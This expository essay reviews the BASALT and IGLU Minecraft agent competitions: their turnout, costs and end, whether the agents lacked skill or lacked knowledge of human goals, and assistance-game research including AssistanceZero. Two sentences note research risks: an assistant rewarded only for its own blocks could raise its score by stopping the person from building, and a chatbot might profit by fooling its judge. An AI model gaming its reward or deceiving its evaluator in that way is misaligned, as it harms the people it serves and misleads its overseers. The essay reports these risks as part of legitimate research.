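From 2021 to 2022, the number of teams rose by 70 percent and the number of submissions by 86 percent. Milani and colleagues believe the introductory track was part of the reason. The two submission totals may not be comparable. In 2021 each submission covered one task. In 2022 a main-track submission seems to have covered all four, while an introductory-track submission covered only the shovel.

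Milani and colleagues also think that the new teams were mostly less experienced, since the number that beat the baseline hardly changed (7 in 2021 and 8 in 2022, going by the leaderboards). But experienced teams might also have entered, found the tasks too hard and given up, and the organisers published nothing about the teams' backgrounds. Few of the 2021 teams seem to have come back. Only KAIROS and yamato.kataoka are on both leaderboards, although a team could have returned under another name.

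Far more teams took part in 2022 than in 2021, but they did not clearly bring more new methods. The organisers counted about five original methods in 2021. The 2022 retrospective describes five approaches, from the three winners and two other teams that won research prizes, and one of these, voggite's, was an improved version of the organisers' cloned agent. Other teams may have tried something new without winning anything.

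IGLU grew much faster, with about eleven times as many participants and submissions as the year before. Kiseleva and colleagues credit most of this growth to their work to make the contest easier to enter, including the faster game and the better baseline. They designed the baseline so that people with little experience of reinforcement learning could work on its language part, and two of the three teams that won prizes in the building track worked on that part. Around 21 September, a month before the building track closed, IGLU's organizers announced a new baseline for it and $1,500 in extra prizes on the contest's AIcrowd forum.

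Most of the new activity was in the track on clarifying questions, where entrants never had to run the game. That track received 696 of the 1,078 submissions. The building track had 15 active teams, and the three prize-winners made 138 of its 382 submissions.

A good baseline attracts entrants, but it also largely determines what most of them work on. Shah and colleagues saw this after the first BASALT contest and recommended supplying more baselines and better tutorials, partly so that teams that only modify a baseline would produce more varied solutions. But in 2022, BASALT's baseline was again a single cloned agent, now built on VPT. The VPT models were also awkward to train within the contest's limits. The largest has half a billion parameters, and training it in the usual way takes about 8 GB of memory for the parameters and the training algorithm's records, before any images. The contest's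 graphics processor had only 12 GB. Voggite avoided the problem by training only a small network.

### What it cost to enter and to run

In 2021 BASALT offered $500 towards computing to anyone who lacked the resources to take part. The organisers approved 26 of 27 applications, which would come to $13,000, more than the contest's $11,000 in main prizes. Since so few of the some 300 registrants applied, a lack of money for computing probably didn't keep most people away. The time teams had to spend was a larger obstacle. The organisers also offered the top three teams co-authorship of the contest report, and a paper can count for more than a prize in this field.

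The prize money for new ideas rose from a $500 creativity prize in 2021, less than 5 percent of the main prizes, to $5,000 in research prizes in 2022, out of a $20,000 pool. According to AIcrowd's launch post, the 2022 research prizes were also open to negative results, such as evidence that correcting an agent's behaviour doesn't help. This made sense because the most ambitious entries tend to fail. Even so, $1,000 shared among a team is a small reward for months of work on an untested method, and the number of new methods did not visibly rise.

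The 2022 contest also offered a $100,000 "Blue Sky" award for any agent that reached human level on at least three of the four tasks, meaning that judges preferred its videos to those of human players at least half the time. KAIROS's 2021 agent had done this on the waterfall task in the team's own study, against unremarkable human recordings. No agent in the 2022 contest came close to human level on three tasks, so the award probably affected publicity more than teams' choice of methods.

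The cost of judging limited how large BASALT could become. The 2022 rules allowed up to 50 teams into the first round. At that year's cost of about $870 per player, judging 50 teams would have cost about $44,000, more than twice the regular prize pool. Judging each team less thoroughly would have saved money but made the ranking less reliable. IGLU didn't have this problem because a program did the scoring.

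Judging also took time. In 2021, BASALT's organisers announced the winners only about a week before the conference workshop, although fewer teams had entered than expected. They recommended leaving three months between the deadline and the workshop in future. In 2022, they asked teams to choose their final submissions on 3 November, about a month before IGLU's session at NeurIPS.

Both contests depended on sponsors. Open Philanthropy, Microsoft, AI Journal, OpenAI and Google supported the first BASALT contest. Its 2022 sponsors were the FTX Future Fund, Microsoft, Encultured AI and AI Journal. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, eight days after the deadline for BASALT teams to choose their final submissions. Milani and colleagues thank the fund but don't say how much it gave or whether the bankruptcy affected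 the contest. Kiseleva and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and the Russian institute AIRI backed IGLU in 2021. Microsoft, Amazon and Google backed it in 2022, when the prize pool was $16,500.

### After the second contests

There is no sign that either series ran again. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues refer to "the completion of two years" of BASALT contests and present the tasks as a permanent benchmark, with software for judging new agents against the 2022 players. One organiser had already written, in the discussion under the launch post, *BASALT*, that in the longer run the benchmark excited them more than the competition.

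A benchmark has no deadline and doesn't require organisers to pay for judging every year, but nobody checks the entries. The organiser who preferred a benchmark accepted that it would rely on researchers to follow the rules. Work on the Diamond task gave some reason to worry about this. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues write that many methods said to solve the task gave the agent the game's full internal state, simplified the game or built in a lot of human knowledge. They therefore set common rules for later tests, though Ryu and colleagues did not follow the rule on human judges.

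IGLU's organisers did not announce an end to the contest. Their first retrospective ended with plans for the next contest, but the second ends with a summary of their work and no plans for a third. A copy of IGLU's website still shows the 2022 timetable, but this is only weak evidence that the contest had stopped, because research groups often leave old pages online. Several of the organisers continued the work by releasing the contest's data and developing IGOR.

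Language models may well have reduced interest in training agents inside games, though OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, weeks after both contests had closed. There is some evidence for this effect. In IGLU, the language track was already the more popular one. Much of the later work on IGLU's kind of task gives a language model the instructions and a description of the blocks, and leaves out the problem of moving around. Learning from human feedback also had a large new application in chatbots, where researchers could collect comparisons of short texts instead of five-minute videos.

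ChatGPT's release doesn't explain the low turnout, though, because BASALT's turnout was lowest in 2021 and both contests were growing when they stopped. On MineRL's chat server, messages fell from 7,047 in 2021 to 5,800 in 2022, and new users from 955 to 731, but most of 2022 had passed before ChatGPT came out. The server also hosted the Diamond contest in 2021, which may account for the drop.

The organisers did not give language models as a reason for stopping either. Kiseleva and colleagues wrote that language models had made it even more important to make agents interactive. Researchers also kept using Minecraft, often to test language models.

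BASALT may also have ended for more ordinary reasons. It was expensive to judge, one of its sponsors had collapsed, and some of its organisers had changed jobs. Between the two retrospectives, Shah moved from Berkeley to the AI company DeepMind, and Anssi Kanervisto moved from the University of Eastern Finland to Microsoft Research. None of this proves why there was no third contest, but each would have made one harder to organise even if ChatGPT had never appeared.

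## Did the agents lack skill, or lack knowledge of what people wanted?

More entrants would not necessarily have made the results clearer, because a bad waterfall can have two causes. The agent may have been too unskilled at climbing, placing blocks and pouring water for its understanding of the task to matter. Or it may have had those skills but not understood what the description asked for. Practice in the game can improve the agent's skill, but a lack of understanding calls for better learning from people, which both contests set out to study.

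### What the results suggest

VPT let every agent in the 2022 BASALT contest find its way around, yet the best of them still finished well behind the human players, so navigation was not the main obstacle. But navigation is the easiest of the skills involved, and Milani and colleagues found that the agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently, which also take skill.

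The gaps on the individual tasks also suggest that the agents lacked skill. The best agent came closest to the human players on the waterfall task, which has the vaguest description, and was furthest behind on the animal pen task, which has the most concrete one. If agents had mostly failed to understand what people wanted, they should have done worst where the descriptions were vaguest. However, judges probably disagree more about beauty than about whether a pen contains two cows, and disagreement pushes ratings closer together, which may partly explain the smaller gap on the waterfall task.

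The best evidence that agents lacked knowledge of what people wanted comes from GoUp, the 2022 winner. It made waterfalls nearly as often as humans did, but did badly on location and on the photograph. This evidence is ambiguous, because GoUp's network for recognising mountain tops was trained on only 250 pictures of them. GoUp may have had a reasonable rule for choosing a location but failed to recognise the places that fit it.

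Knowing when to stop is a clearer test of whether agents lacked skill or knowledge, since pressing Escape takes no dexterity. Agents trained by behavioral cloning did it badly, although the recordings showed when players had stopped. This suggests that the agents mostly failed to learn what people wanted from the recordings, even though the information was there.

The scripts' wins can't show whether skill or knowledge of what people wanted mattered more, because the scripts supplied both. The people who wrote them understood the goal, and a script for pouring water also supplies the skill of pouring it. The KAIROS team's own comparison doesn't settle this, because its two scripted agents differed only in how they walked.

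IGLU has separate tests for the two abilities, and agents did poorly on both. The organisers' building agent left most structures unfinished even when it received the exact target, so understanding the Architect perfectly would not have been enough. GPT-4, which only had to list the blocks, still got most of the instructions wrong.

In both contests, lack of skill probably limited the agents more than not knowing what people wanted. The lack of knowledge showed most clearly in the waterfall task, where GoUp's scripts already handled the pouring.

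### An experiment that would separate them

A proper test would pair each agent with a person in two ways. In one, the person makes the decisions (where to build, what to build, when to press Escape) and the agent carries them out. In the other, the agent decides and a skilled player carries out its decisions without improving on them. With the ordinary agent and the ordinary human player, this makes four combinations:

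| | Agent's decisions | Person's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent carries them out** | An ordinary entry | Measures the agent's skill |
| **Person carries them out** | Measures the agent's grasp of the goal | An ordinary human player |

The experimenter would have to keep the worlds, starting items, time limits and judges the same, and rate all four players together, since a TrueSkill score depends on the opponents.

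All four combinations are necessary. Suppose an agent makes good decisions in 40 percent of attempts and can carry out good decisions in 30 percent. If the two are independent, it succeeds in 12 percent of attempts. It would succeed in 30 percent if a person made the decisions, and in 40 percent if a person carried out the agent's decisions. A team that tested only the first change would more than double the success rate and might conclude that understanding had been the main problem, although the second change would have helped more.

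Nobody ran this experiment on the contest agents. Some newer benchmarks isolate one half of it. *MineCEraft*, for example, drops the dialogue from the Architect and Builder game to test construction alone, and doesn't allow the floating blocks that made many of the dialogue structures awkward to build. A low score there would be little evidence of whether a model can work out what someone wants but hasn't said.

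### The assistance game, formally

Neither contest had a formal model of a machine working out a person's goal while helping with it, but one already existed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game. The game consists of:

- a set of states *s*, such as every arrangement of blocks and players;
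- a set of actions for the person, $a^H$, and another for the machine, $a^M$;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted;
- a set of possible goals, with θ standing for the actual one;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^M; \theta)$, which both players receive;
- a probability for each combination of starting state and goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

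At the start, the person learns θ and the machine does not. At each step both see the current state, act, and see what the other did. They try to maximise the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^M_t; \theta)\right]$$

The machine is rewarded when the person gets what they want, but it doesn't take on the person's desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that notices its owner wants coffee every morning. The robot should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to want coffee itself.

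The machine keeps a belief *b*, which is a probability for every possible goal, and revises it with Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta')}$$

Here $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is the chance that a person with goal θ would take that action in that state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies doesn't require the machine to remember the whole history of the game, because the current state and its belief about θ are enough. That makes the problem exponentially easier than general games in which two cooperating players know different things, though it is still hard.

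### One block and three possible structures

Suppose one block is in place and the person wants one of three four-block structures: a tower, a row along the ground, or an upright square two blocks wide and two high. The machine initially assigns each the same probability. The person then puts a second block on top of the first.

The machine needs a model of how people build. Suppose that when only one of the two placements, on top or beside, is right, a person picks it 9 times in 10. Both are right for the square, so a person who wants the square picks each half the time.

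| Structure | Belief before | Chance of placing on top | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Square | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Row | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The last column is the product divided by the sum of the products, 0.50.

If the machine gains 1 point for a block that belongs and loses 1 for a block that doesn't, it should put a third block on top. The expected score for that move is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, compared with −0.2 for placing a block beside the bottom one and 0 for doing nothing. If the penalty for a wrong block were more than 1.5 points, the machine would do better to wait and watch.

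Now suppose that the machine adds its block and the person breaks it. If people break a wrong block 9 times in 10 and a right one 1 time in 10, the probability of the tower falls from 0.60 to 0.14 and that of the square rises to 0.71, without the person typing anything.

The answer depends heavily on how the machine assumes people behave. If it assumed that people place blocks at random, it would learn nothing from the second block. If it assumed that they never make mistakes, one mistake by someone who wanted a row would reduce the row's probability to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

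The person also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an office in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so somebody working alone would make two staples. The machine would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 on the machine's.

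A demonstration that does the task well can therefore teach poorly. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, the same researchers compared an expert, which went straight to the best spot and stayed there, with a teacher, which visited both good areas. The machine inferred the reward better from the teacher and then earned more reward itself. BASALT's contractors were in the expert's position because they had to complete the task. A contractor trying to teach might have photographed one waterfall from several places to show which views were worse.

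### How far the contests were from this game

| | Assistance game | BASALT | IGLU 2022, building | IGLU 2022, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the goal? | Only the person | Everyone has the description, and the judges supply the taste | The person who wrote the instruction | The person who wrote the instruction |
| When does evidence arrive? | At every step | Before the attempt, as recordings and feedback | Before the attempt, as instructions | Once, as an instruction and a half-built structure |
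| Can the machine ask? | Yes, if questions are among its actions | Only during training | No | Yes, but nobody answers |
| Does the person adapt? | Yes | Only if the team collects live feedback | No | No |

BASALT most resembles a special case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship, in which the machine first learns and then works alone. But in BASALT, a task's goal was the same in every attempt. Every waterfall agent had to satisfy the same one-paragraph description, so a team could work out what people liked before the agent ran, as both winners largely did. An agent able to discover a particular person's wishes would have gained nothing from that ability.

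IGLU's goals did vary from one attempt to the next, so its Builder had to infer them. But the Architect was a recording, so it could not respond to a misplaced block, and the Builder had no reason to try something to see how the Architect would react. The human game behind IGLU, in which players could converse freely, was much closer to an assistance game.

### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft assistant in an assistance game. In their game, MBAG, a person and the assistant build a house in a grid 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, but only the person can see the plan. Each can move one step, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to the blocks and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The plans are scaled-down versions of houses people built in an earlier study. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰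 possible goals, while previous research on assistance games had used fewer than 20.

An assistant can help with some parts of building a house while knowing little about the person's plan. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but it would need to know much more about the plan to decorate the finished house.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in tests that amounted to roughly half of the four-way experiment. When PPO could see the plan, it built 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while human participants built 42 percent. When the plan was hidden, a PPO assistant at first contributed nothing, and after much tuning it built only 7 percent. The game's rules and the algorithm were the same in both cases, so a lack of building skill can't explain the failure this time.

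PPO learned to do almost nothing because of the reward signal. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places wrong blocks and loses points. The reward also depends on what the person does, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant helped. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding PPO only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then increase its reward by stopping the person from building.

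Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. At each step:

1. The network reads the history of the game and estimates, for every place in the grid, how likely each type of block is to belong there.
2. It also predicts what the person will do next.
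3. A search tries out sequences of moves, using the predictions to fill in the person's moves and the points each block would earn.
4. The assistant makes the move that the search visited most often, or nearly so.

The network estimates the probability of a block at each place, without listing all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. In the three-structure example, it would assign 0.60 to the place on top of the column and 0.40 to the place beside the bottom block. These probabilities are enough to estimate a block's value because the game scores blocks one at a time. The estimates rely on memory of what the person did earlier. In an ablation test, a version without memory built none of the house, while the full version built about 25 percent.

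#### A simulated person to practise with

AssistanceZero needs far more practice than real people could provide, so the researchers had to simulate a person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that tried to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Models trained to imitate the recorded people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, finishing at most 71 percent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 percent for people. Laidlaw and colleagues think this happened because small errors accumulated, a problem that also affected imitation-trained agents in BASALT. The best model, piKL, searches for good moves but favours those an imitation model would make, and it finished 91 percent.

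The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two imitators. One had learned to predict the simulated person's actions without seeing the plan, and was comparable to programmers' autocomplete tools. The other was trained further on recordings of the human helper. The table also includes the earlier test against PPO, which used a cloned person.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
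|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Clone | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Clone | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| piKL | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Imitator of the human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitator had only nine sessions with a human helper to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised on the training houses with the true score available. So the comparison shows what practice in an assistance game can add to a small set of recordings, but not that imitation would fail with many more. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out a method trained on people's comparisons. They argue that a judge could hardly tell whether one step left was more helpful than one step up, and more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements.

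#### Sixteen real players

The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human helper, in varying order. Participants weren't told which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

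The human expert was almost a full point ahead of the assistant. The paper's main text calls this gap "sizeable", which is fairer than one caption's description of the assistant as nearly as helpful as the expert.

AssistanceZero is the strongest evidence that a hidden goal is an obstacle in its own right, but it doesn't settle what went wrong in BASALT. Its game removes most of the difficulty of acting, because an agent places a block by naming its position instead of aiming a mouse. The assistant also trains on an exact score for every goal. To train this way on the waterfall task, somebody would first have to write a reward function for each taste a judge might have, which BASALT's organisers thought nobody could do. The two players can't talk to each other, and the simulated person follows a fixed strategy, so it can't learn to teach the assistant in the way Hadfield-Menell and colleagues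 describe, though real players may have tried to.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. Because the judge would see the task description, the chatbot would no longer gain by fooling the user, though it might still gain by fooling the judge.

### Work since AssistanceZero

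A machine can make the person impossible to help if it has the wrong idea of how people behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with two Tetris shapes, one of them an L. After the first two blocks, a person who wants the L can correctly place the next block on top or beside, and a person who wants the other shape must place it beside. Suppose the machine assumes that the person builds as if alone. If its belief in the other shape was *b*, then after a block placed beside it becomes

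$$b' = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.25, the new belief is only 0.40, so the machine finishes the L. It also finishes the L if the person places the block on top instead. Whenever *b* starts below one third, a person who wants the other shape can't stop the machine from finishing the L.

The remedy is for the machine to assume that the person is choosing moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would have placed the block on top, because that move is unambiguous, so a block placed beside must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step and gives the best possible result. These games require each goal to have a distinguishing move, which a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses is unlikely to provide at every step. Other researchers have worried that such a machine will misread people who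 aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, and so leaves them more control.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how well a person and a machine can learn to work together over many rounds, when the person's goal may change each round and the machine sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. Their efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the total reward earned by the best fixed pair of strategies. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The total shortfall from this share grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over *T* rounds, which is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. If the two players agree on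 a code beforehand, the growth drops to about $\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 per round.

The result is a worst-case guarantee, so an assistant may do much better on houses, which have a lot of regular structure. A more serious practical limitation is that the person also has to follow an algorithm, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues did not test their methods on people.

*MindZero* (2026) deals with a smaller version of the Builder's problem. A simulated person wants to join two blocks of particular colours, and a helper watches each move, guesses which blocks they are and tries to speed up the work. Guessing late saves the person little time, but guessing early and wrongly can waste a lot of it, because the helper works towards the wrong goal before correcting its guess. The helper also has to come up with the possible goals itself, whereas the three-structure example assumed a list of them.

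*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that writes computer code alongside a person without trying to guess the person's goal. It completes only the text that another language model can easily predict, then hands back control when the person has a real choice to make. Digging out the foundation in MBAG is similar help, since it suits almost any house. The approach relies on the person staying to make the remaining choices, whereas a BASALT agent worked alone and had to choose the cliff itself.
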